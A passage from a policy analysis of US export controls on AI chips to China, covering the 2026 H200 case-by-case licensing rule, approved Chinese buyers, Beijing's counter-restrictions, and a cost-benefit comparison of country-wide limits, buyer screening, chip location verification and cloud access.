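Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips regardless of the US controls. The association itself mentions self-sufficiency as a stated Chinese goal, and Huawei would surely have gained some customers without the controls. But Beijing's policy does not seem to have moved many buyers by itself. Even PLA units, which had the strongest reasons to avoid American suppliers, seem to have preferred American chips in 2020. In early 2025 Chinese customers were still buying several billion dollars' worth of H20s a quarter. Sales stopped that April because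 Washington required a licence, so the controls, not Beijing's policy, caused the immediate loss.

The cause of Nvidia's lost Chinese sales is less clear from the autumn of 2025. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large Chinese orders "never materialized" in the quarter to October, according to Climateer Invest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed "geopolitical issues" and growing competition in China. "Geopolitical issues" could refer to American licensing, Chinese pressure on buyers or both. A year later Washington had begun to license some H200 sales, but Nvidia still assumed no Chinese revenue from data-centre processors in its forecasts. An outright American ban can no longer explain that assumption, though a company may simply leave out sales it can't count on.

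The New York Fed study helps separate the two causes by comparing Chinese companies that BIS had listed with Chinese companies it had not. A national policy of self-reliance should affect both groups, so a difference between them points to the American controls. Listed companies formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and the Chinese share of their suppliers rose. They had about as many suppliers as before, which suggests that they replaced the American ones instead of doing without. Revenue also rose at non-American companies that already supplied them.

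The comparison is imperfect because the study's year-by-year estimates matched Chinese companies by number of trading partners, not industry. Most listed companies were in telecommunications, transport and electronics, and if Beijing pushed self-reliance harder in those industries than in others, that push accounts for some of the difference. The study also covers all kinds of goods, many of them easier to replace than an AI chip.

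The two causes also strengthen each other, so they can't be separated exactly. Before 2022, a manager whom officials urged to buy Huawei chips could answer that Nvidia's were better and that Nvidia would deliver. After April 2025, when one notice from Washington stopped H20 shipments in the middle of a quarter, the manager could no longer say that Nvidia would deliver. Once a company has rewritten its software for Huawei's processors, it has less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington later allows the sale. By late 2026 the shift could probably continue on Beijing's policy alone, but American controls had made much of it happen sooner.

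If the forecast of Huawei's output that Bresnick cites is right, Chinese designers have for now gained more would-be customers than they can supply. Huawei's customers can pay for its next designs, but the limits on chipmaking equipment restrict how many of those chips it can build.

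## What happened when Washington returned to approving buyers one by one?

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell one class of restricted AI chip to China. Every sale still needed a licence, but BIS would now judge each application on its facts. The best-known chip in the class was Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, which Chinese companies had never been able to import freely.

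The return to case-by-case approval tested the claim that officials cannot tell which buyers serve the military, and it gave officials more information than they had before 2022. Under the old military end-use and end-user rule, they saw a sale only if the seller already suspected its customer of military ties. Now they would see every lawful sale in advance, with a file on the buyer.

### What the January rule required

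The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It covers chips with a computing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2022 limit began at 4,800 on the same computing scale. The bureau gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips the revision covers.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial if a seller ships the same chip from another country, or if a Chinese company wants it for a site abroad. Tencent might therefore get a licence to install H200s in Shenzhen but would probably be refused one for Singapore, even though American inspectors would not need China's commerce ministry to arrange a visit there.

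The H200 is made in Taiwan, so under this policy Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. An American laboratory then tests a sample, and the government collects a 25 per cent import tariff that President Trump proclaimed on 14 January. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security suggest in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the detour may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

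To get case-by-case review, a seller has to certify that it meets a long list of conditions. Americans hold the evidence for some of these conditions, but the evidence for others is in China.

| What the seller must certify or supply | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The chip's performance is within the limits, as a laboratory test confirms | United States |
| China's total is at most half of what American customers have received of the same chip, measured in computing power | United States |
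| The sale delays no American order and takes no factory capacity from American users | United States and Taiwan |
| The chips are not for a military use or user | China |
| The buyer screens its own customers, and has named the remote users in China and certain other countries | China |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | China |

For the military condition, BIS reused the definitions in section 744.21, so the seller answers for military end users that BIS has never named as well as for those on its lists. The seller must also confirm that no organisation on the Entity List takes part in the deal, and that neither kind of organisation will get remote access to the chips. (Because the Bureau of Industry and Security had suspended the Affiliates Rule, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company did not automatically count as listed.)

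BIS also tried to keep the PLA from benefiting from the computing or models of honest companies. If a buyer rents out computing time, the seller has to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will give a military user access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The buyer and its customers also must not transfer a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company from publishing a model it trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download it. The rule contains no exception for published models. Alibaba, which rents out computing and publishes models, was among the first companies to get a licence.

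BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. It expected about 100 more applications a year, which is few enough for officials to study each buyer closely. But the bureau had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*.

### The administration's reasons

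Nobody in the administration seems to have argued that military buyers had become easier to recognise. In the press release for the rule, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump spoke of American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers in remarks quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule cites the security benefits of American leadership in AI and does not mention military-civil fusion.

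Politics also favoured approving sales. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a promise by Trump to allow H200 sales after his 2025 summit with Xi. The government stood to collect a quarter of the value of every approved sale and was using the chips in trade talks. These motives make it harder to treat the episode as a test of screening, because an approval may mean that officials judged the buyer safe or that they thought the sale was worth some risk.

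### The objection that nobody can check

Egan and Sanders published a criticism the day after the rule took effect, calling its safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". A buyer in China can pass chips to someone else after they arrive. Egan and Sanders cited Sophgo, the company suspected of ordering chips for Huawei, as an example of the risk posed by intermediaries. They also argued that military-civil fusion "removes meaningful distinctions" between private companies and the military.

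That last claim goes further than the evidence supports, since most Chinese technology companies appear to do no military work, and public contract notices identify many of those that do. But the objection holds without it. Testing an H200 in a California laboratory can show how fast it runs, but not who will use it in Hangzhou. BIS depends on the seller for that information, and the seller depends on the buyer. If the buyer is a cloud company, it depends in turn on its tenants.

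Egan and Sanders thought the remote users were the hardest part. The rule assumes that a company such as Alibaba will screen its customers and report them to Washington even when the Communist Party wants otherwise, but they pointed out that Chinese law requires commercial firms to assist military and security bodies. A buyer could certify honestly and receive an order from the authorities months later. As a partial remedy, they suggested technology that reports a chip's location, which Nvidia has reportedly developed. It could help detect a server that had been moved to a naval base, but not a naval engineer on the base who logs in to a server elsewhere.

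They were also worried about volume. They estimated that American customers had bought about 1.7 million H200s, so the 50 per cent cap would allow China up to 850,000. Including AMD's MI325X raised the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice what they expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. Their estimate of Chinese output averages two widely different forecasts, and they admit it could be much too low.

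### The licences

The licensing figures became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to release records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Sellers had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, so the first came before the January rule.

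News reports singled out four buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries (social media, games and cloud computing) | 150,000 |
| Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing) | 75,000 |
| Baidu (search) | 43,000 |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 |

Together they account for 272,000 chips, less than a third of the total. Some of the other buyers appear in earlier reporting. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* lists TikTok owner ByteDance and online retailer JD.com. It also reports that each buyer could buy up to 75,000 H200s and that Lenovo and Foxconn had licences as distributors. In July, Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips documents show* added the telecommunications company ZTE.

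BIS approved about 26 per cent of the chips that sellers requested. Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), from the Chinese business press, puts the requests for Alibaba and its subsidiaries at 948,950 chips, roughly thirteen times the 75,000 that Alibaba got. For Tencent, Baidu and BYD, its figures for requests and approvals match exactly. But 75,000 was also the reported limit for any one buyer, so the difference isn't clear evidence that officials distrusted Alibaba. The approved total is also close to Egan and Sanders's estimate of the volume cap, which may be a coincidence. Some of the remaining 2.5 million chips may have been in applications that officials had yet to decide or that sellers had withdrawn. Neither the total nor the Alibaba figure shows how often BIS refused a buyer because of military ties.

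In its release, the committee accuses Nvidia of asking to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales to Chinese companies, but does not name the fronts or claim that BIS approved them. If BIS rejected them, the records would show case-by-case review working as intended.

### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

According to the committee's release, the Pentagon has designated Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that the other two highlighted buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the same Pentagon list.

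The Pentagon draws up this list under a defence law enacted in January 2021. The law covers companies that the PLA owns or controls, as well as "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. A company may qualify as a contributor without having sold the PLA anything, for instance by joining research projects with the industry ministry or by operating in an officially designated fusion zone. Listing mainly affects a company's dealings with the Pentagon, and does not by itself stop American firms from selling goods to a listed company.

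A listing is therefore evidence that one American department sees a connection between the company and China's defence industry, but poor evidence that the company would use H200s for military work or hand them to someone who would. BYD, for example, makes cars, and 4,000 chips is a plausible number for developing driver-assistance software.

BIS could also approve these buyers without breaking its own rule, because the January conditions refer to section 744.21 and the Entity List but not to the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr, which cites Bloomberg Law. Those buyers were not yet on the list for officials to check, but officials could presumably have found much of the information the Pentagon relied on.

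The approvals raise problems for both sides of the argument about fusion. If the Pentagon is right about these companies, BIS licensed military suppliers, knowingly or not, including some of China's best-known businesses. BIS is right only if a large private company can have enough contact with the state to earn a military label and still be a reasonable customer for 75,000 chips. The two departments had access to much the same intelligence, so they seem to disagree mostly about how much of a connection should count. BIS faced that question in 2020, when it declined to set a minimum amount of military work, and the January rule left it unresolved.

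### Beijing's own permits

Buyers needed Beijing's consent as well as an American licence. Egan and Sanders report that in January Chinese customs authorities told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Officials were also reportedly discussing exemptions for research and for universities. Beijing published no formal ban, which left it free to tighten or relax the restriction.

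Beijing then relaxed its restrictions, at least on paper. During a visit by Huang to China, it approved applications from technology companies for more than 400,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA stock gains pre market*. Regulators were still writing the conditions. In mid-May, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips had shipped, although about ten Chinese companies had American approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing, which he said was protecting its own chip industry.

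His explanation is probably right. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites him and reports that China refused most H200 deliveries.

Beijing's permits make it harder to judge whether approving buyers one by one works. They kept the number of delivered chips low, which limited any harm from a bad American decision. But they also let the Chinese government influence which approved companies received chips, even though the American review was supposed to keep those chips from that government's armed forces. The reported exemptions would favour universities and research institutes, the kind of buyer that American officials find hardest to assess.

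### Sales, and then a halt

Some chips did reach China. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

She did not say how many chips this represented, but the number can be roughly estimated from a smaller purchase. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,500 for each of the two H200s it bought that October. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 39,000 chips, or about 78,000 if large customers paid half as much. Both estimates are less than a tenth of the number of chips BIS had approved.

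| Stage | Amount | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' requests | 3.4 million chips | Why BIS did not approve the rest |
| American licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 chips | Whether Beijing would admit them |
| Chinese approvals | More than 400,000 H200s | Whether buyers met the conditions |
| Sales in the quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion, perhaps 39,000 to 78,000 chips | Who uses them now |

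EconoTimes (2026) reports that the released records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so the figure of 879,868 counts approved chips rather than chips China has received. The label is consistent with the sales that Nvidia's Kress reported, because the approvals run only to May and those sales came later.

In the same call, Kress announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, but several are possible. Beijing was rejecting most of the chips. Huang had resigned the previous week, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's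 market. The board also set up a committee to oversee export controls. None of these is a finding that a licensed buyer had misused its chips, and Nvidia could have stopped for commercial reasons alone.

### The rule of 16 November

The day before Kress spoke, BIS had released the rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It took effect when it was published on 19 November. BIS's summary lists four sets of changes, none of which withdraws the January policy. Unless the detailed provisions ruled it out, Nvidia could still legally apply for licences when it stopped selling H200s.

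BIS normally drafts export controls, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written this rule. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and officials will review licence applications case by case. A data centre that already supplies Chinese companies with computing above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The threshold also applies across linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one Chinese customer's work over several connected buildings.

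BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. Many in Congress had complained that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Far more money is at stake than in the H200 trade. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year.

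The rule again depends mostly on where a company is headquartered, with one exception based on use. Data centres need no licence to run "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, because BIS considers them a lesser threat. Officials had made no such distinction among Chinese uses of AI chips in 2022. The exception will work only if the data centre can tell a recommender from another kind of model, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not check what its customers run on them.

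### Could the test have detected diversion?

No public evidence shows that a licensed H200 reached the PLA, but this is not very reassuring because there was too little time to find any. No licensed H200s had shipped by mid-May, so by the time of Nvidia's halt the oldest had been in China for about six months at most, and many for much less. By comparison, BIS took 22 months to list the supplier Sitonholy after researchers publicly named it.

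Even a confirmed sighting would be hard to interpret, because smuggled H200s were already in circulation. Northwestern Polytechnical University rented servers with H200s in January 2026, months before the first licensed chip shipped, so the two it bought in October could have come from a licensed buyer or from the grey market. Only serial numbers could show which, and the award notice does not give them.

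Small diversions are also easy to miss. Suppose Chinese companies received 60,000 licensed H200s and 16 of them, as many chips as a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025, were secretly moved elsewhere. If inspectors checked 1,000 of the 60,000 at random, they would have about a 24 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. They could do better by counting every chip, which is feasible with only about ten large buyers but was not under the old system, when officials faced thousands of customers and shipments. But even a full count would not reveal a PLA contractor renting the 16 chips without moving them.

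Licensing a few very large companies is also little evidence of whether BIS could screen the hard cases among the PLA's suppliers, which are small private firms and ordinary universities. Tencent and ByteDance are among the most closely watched companies in China, and officials did not need a licensing system to learn who they were. None of the buyers named so far is a small private firm or an ordinary university.

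BIS now has information it lacked before 2022. Sellers had to submit the names of their buyers' intended remote users in China with each application, and PLA award notices identify more than 1,500 of the military's AI contractors. Officials could compare the two sets of names without sending anyone to China, though this would not catch a user who gave a false name.

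## When is a country-wide limit worth its cost?

Even if officials compared every name in a licence application with the PLA's contract notices, they would miss some military users. A limit on all of China also leaks, because people smuggle chips. The choice is therefore between two leaky systems, and it depends on how much less leaks under the stricter one and what the improvement costs. CSET described it in 2022 as weighing "absolute gains from trade" against "relative gains in Chinese military power". As an inequality, a country-wide limit is better than buyer screening if

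(A − B) × h > T + S

A is the number of chips that reach the Chinese military in a year if officials screen buyers, and B is the number that reach it if they refuse every buyer in China. Each of these chips does harm h to American security. T is the value of the civilian trade the limit ends, and S is the cost of Chinese companies replacing American chips sooner than they otherwise would.

### What to count

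Analysts can estimate A and B only roughly, and h hardly at all. A unit that cracks passwords may do more damage with four servers than a logistics office does with forty. The damage also depends on timing, since a chip that arrives a year late does no harm during that year.

T should include only trade that screening would have allowed. It is smaller than the lost revenue because sellers save the cost of making the chips and may find other customers for them. US officials may choose to count only American losses, but T is larger if it also includes the losses of Chinese hospitals and start-ups. Procurement data cannot settle the disagreement over whose losses to count.

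Narrow controls, as well as broad ones, can push Chinese companies to find substitutes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied the narrow military end-use rule of 2007 by comparing goods on the rule's list with goods that had narrowly missed being included. Affected Chinese firms imported much less of the controlled products and raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent. Their patenting rose by 41.3 per cent, and by 65.1 per cent in related technologies.

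Buyer screening therefore has its own substitution cost, so S should include only the additional substitution cost of a country-wide limit. The percentages describe the affected firms, not Chinese industry as a whole. Advanced AI chips are also probably harder to replace than most goods on the 2007 list.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose China would import a million advanced chips a year under buyer screening. The military wants 5,000 and gets 4,500 through front companies and careless buyers. Under a country-wide limit, smugglers bring in 100,000 chips a year and the military gets 3,000. The limit therefore keeps 1,500 chips a year from the military. If each of those chips would have done $1 million of harm, the limit prevents $1.5 billion of harm a year.

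China as a whole receives 900,000 fewer chips. American sellers find other customers for half of them and lose $10,000 in profit on each of the other 450,000, so T is $4.5 billion. If S is $2 billion, the limit costs $6.5 billion and prevents $1.5 billion of harm. It would pay for itself only if each chip did more than about $4.3 million of harm.

Counting the benefit of delay does not change the answer much. If the limit delayed all 4,500 chips by a year and stopped none after that, it would prevent $4.5 billion of harm once, but the trade losses would recur every year.

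Now suppose the military wants 100,000 chips to train a large model of its own. It gets 60,000 under screening and 10,000 under the limit, so the limit keeps 50,000 more chips from it. At the same harm per chip, that prevents $50 billion in harm, far more than the limit's $6.5 billion cost.

### Why volume matters

In this example, a military that wants 5,000 chips needs only 0.5 per cent of China's lawful imports. Screening that kept 99 per cent of the chips with honest civilian users would still let 10,000 reach other users, twice what the military wanted. Under the country-wide limit, the military would need 5 per cent of the smuggled chips, so it could fill an order this small under either system.

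A cluster of 100,000 chips, by contrast, would require either a tenth of China's lawful imports, which officials could hardly overlook, or every smuggled chip in the country.

CNAS (2023) asked, "How many smuggled AI chips are too many?" The answer depends on what the chips are for. If the worry is password cracking and missile simulations, a few thousand are too many, and no enforcement agency is likely to keep smuggling below that level. But a hundred thousand chips scattered among hundreds of owners may be tolerable if the worry is a leading AI model. Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, argues that the controls work despite current smuggling because they impose "a large differential cost on China's AI development". This claim is mainly about Chinese AI as a whole, and it could be true even if PLA laboratories got every chip they ordered.

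### Slowing the models that the military borrows

The better argument for a country-wide limit is that it slows development of the civilian AI that the military uses. McFaul and Bresnick give examples of military uses beyond translation and image comparison. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui sought a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, that had to work with DeepSeek's models and offer "intelligent penetration". Other requests were for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack", and for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick reason that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, so slowing the laboratories will eventually slow the PLA.

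The inequality then needs another term, M, for the harm that the limit prevents by holding back these models:

(A − B) × h + M > T + S

Developers of leading models need far more chips than smugglers can easily supply, which makes the limit more effective. But M is smaller if developers find ways to do without the chips. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and others reportedly also trained on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, which a limit on chips does not directly prevent. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that technical adaptation can offset a shortage of computing. It adds that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed their targets' access to technology but did not ultimately prevent it.

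The table adds an invented M of $8 billion to the small-order case. The last row also includes Chinese civilians' losses, at $5,000 for each of the 900,000 missing chips.

| Case | Harm prevented | Cost | Is the limit worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military wants 5,000 chips | $1.5 billion | $6.5 billion | No |
| Military wants 100,000 chips | $50 billion | $6.5 billion | Yes |
| Military wants 5,000 and borrows civilian models | $9.5 billion | $6.5 billion | Yes |
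| The same, counting Chinese civilians' losses | $9.5 billion | $11 billion | No |

If the calculation includes M, the policy works by imposing losses on civilian AI developers, so exempting even the most trustworthy ones would defeat it.

### What the advocates recommend

*Silicon Twist*, CSET's 2022 study of PLA chip purchases, argues that end-user controls are probably insufficient, but that an embargo on AI chips for China would "alienate regional partners" and endanger the American chip industry in the long run. It instead proposes controls based on chips' physical and technical characteristics, adopted together with allies, particularly Taiwan and South Korea. Ryan Fedasiuk, the lead author, told FedScoop that such controls would give BIS "much more latitude to act at its own initiative". The study also calls for more enforcement staff and better use of Chinese-language sources, and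 acknowledges that there are too many unknowns to answer the larger question confidently.

Four months later, BIS adopted about half of this advice. It defined the restricted chips by their technical features, but its presumption of denial came close to the embargo BIS had been advised to avoid, and it did not wait for Taiwan to pass its own rule.

In 2026 McFaul and Bresnick argued more firmly for limiting access. They decline to judge particular bills, but conclude that tighter restrictions may cost industry something while "inaction risks far graver consequences". That conclusion compares T and S with the harm prevented, but their evidence covers only the harm. They expressly leave the economic trade-offs and China's efforts to replace American chips to others. Their article is good evidence that M is above zero, but it does not show that M is larger than the costs.

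Industry groups focus on the costs of controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association wants controls to be "narrowly tailored" to specific security objectives and adopted by several governments at once. It argues that overseas customers account for more than 80 per cent of American chip sales and so pay for much of the research that keeps American companies ahead. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) calls for a return to "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on few technologies.

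*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China in semiconductors. That hypothetical policy covers every kind of chip, so the figure is far too large for T. The paper's model is more informative about S. In it, mainland Chinese firms gain only about $9 billion in sales, less than half of what South Korean firms gain. The split would probably be different for AI chips, because American rules also apply to most foreign makers of the restricted products, and Chinese designers would be among the few sellers left.

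Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. In a brief on export controls, the International Center for Law and Economics argues that the best policy depends on how one expects AI and Chinese technology to develop. The benefits of a limit come early, while Chinese companies are short of chips, and much of S comes later, when they have built alternatives. A large S is therefore worth accepting for someone who expects the next few years of AI to decide the military balance, but not for someone who expects slow progress in AI and fast progress at Huawei. Lawfare warns that switching between the two policies may produce "the worst of both worlds", because China gets American chips at intervals while American companies lose the stable sales that would justify their research spending.

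### Performance thresholds

Officials can also choose a policy between screening every buyer and refusing them all, and the usual proposals each fix a different weakness of screening. A performance threshold, like the one BIS set in 2022, removes the problem of hidden military buyers and their unlisted suppliers for chips above the threshold, but every weakness of screening remains for chips below it, as military orders for the A800 showed.

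The threshold also has to measure what military users need from a chip. IFP's *The H20 Problem* urged BIS to stop shipments of the weakened H20 and, separately, to tighten its controls on chips for inference, which means running a trained model. A military contractor that downloads a trained model needs chips for inference, not a training cluster. Officials can lower the threshold, but each reduction adds customers to T and gives Chinese designers a larger market.

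Congress is close to writing a country-wide limit into law. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Weaker advanced chips could still go to approved buyers, but Congress would have 30 days to block the licences.

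### Approved-buyer lists

An approved-buyer list reverses the Entity List's default by barring a company from buying until BIS has examined it, so a food trader that suddenly becomes a GPU dealer cannot buy chips right away. BIS already has such a list for data centres, whose operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

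What happens after a sale is approved is harder to control. Avellar and Grunewald think that using corporate filings to check a customer's ownership more deeply works well before a sale but cannot provide continuing supervision. Because BIS has so few staff, they would let private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the later checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. Chinese companies would also need Beijing's permission to admit the auditors, as they do for American officials.

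In the invented example, suppose ten approved companies could buy 500,000 of the million chips. China would then be missing 400,000 chips instead of 900,000, and T would fall from $4.5 billion to $2 billion. But the largest buyers would probably be the companies that train the best models, so much of M would disappear too. (The H200 licences of 2026 had the same weakness, since Alibaba was among the buyers.) An approved-buyer list therefore suits a government that worries about chips reaching PLA units, but it does little about the PLA's use of civilian models unless it excludes the leading developers, even honest ones.

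### Chips that report their location

According to CNAS (2024), the controls apply to everyone in China because neither exporters nor officials can reliably learn who holds a chip after export. Chips that report their location would supply part of that information.

Advanced AI chips contain a cryptographic key they can use to prove their identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal can travel at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the speed of light, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, for example, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away.

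Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the method would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, very little compared with the value of the trade at stake. But a chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so officials would not notice a diversion in transit until the chip failed to report. Smugglers could also manipulate the network to hide a chip's location, or take over a landmark server. CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found signal timing more cost-effective than physical inspection and recommend combining it with a few visits.

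Smugglers can fool inspectors who rely on site visits alone. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors allege that smugglers filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips had gone to another country would struggle to get them back in time.

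The industry association has called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but on 30 November it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to run software that can track its chips for government audits, Faisal reports.

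The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or something like it for exported AI chips, and lawmakers are attaching it to the same defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could clear a site before an audit they expected.

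All this would help a country-wide limit more than it would help buyer screening. To enforce a limit on China, officials need to know only whether a chip is in China, and CNAS (2025) proposes software that would let an owner prove it is not. To screen buyers inside China, officials would have to distinguish an internet company's data centre from a naval laboratory that might be across the road. That would require landmark servers nearby, which Beijing would have to tolerate, and the signal would still not identify who was logged in.

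In the invented example, tracking might cut the number of smuggled chips from 100,000 to 20,000, and the number of those that reach the military from 3,000 to 1,000. The limit would then keep 3,500 chips from the military instead of 1,500. That would be worth $3.5 billion, still less than the $6.5 billion cost without M.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, goes beyond reporting by proposing stricter export terms for chips without built-in security. Its examples of such security include meters that detect forbidden uses without revealing the owner's data, limits on how many chips can work together, and licences without which a chip loses much of its usefulness. These features could stop a resold chip from working for its new owner, which reporting alone cannot do. But if an approved company rented its chips to a PLA contractor, the meter would have to identify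 military work from the pattern of computation, and a missile simulation may look much like a civilian one.

### Supervised cloud access

Officials could instead keep the chips outside China and let Chinese customers rent time on them. Nobody in China could then resell the chips. The worst problem with selling chips is that officials cannot undo a sale, but a data centre could cut off a customer that turned out to work for the PLA. Inspectors could also visit the data centre without asking Beijing.

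It remains hard to know who the customer is and what it is computing. A front company can rent computing power as easily as it can buy chips. Avellar and Grunewald consider audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer moderately effective, but nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. They give a weak rating to checks that compare a customer's declared purpose with its known business. BIS would also need clear authority over rented computing, which the Remote Access Security Act would provide, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

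A cloud company can at least measure how much computing each customer uses, so officials could allow small jobs and refuse large ones. Such a cap would let hospitals and universities keep working but prevent developers of leading models from training them on the cloud, which would preserve much of M and reduce T. Chinese developers already use foreign data centres heavily, and Bresnick names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies that train models in them. But a PLA laboratory that needs 16 or 24 chips for a simulation would be well below any cap high enough for a university.
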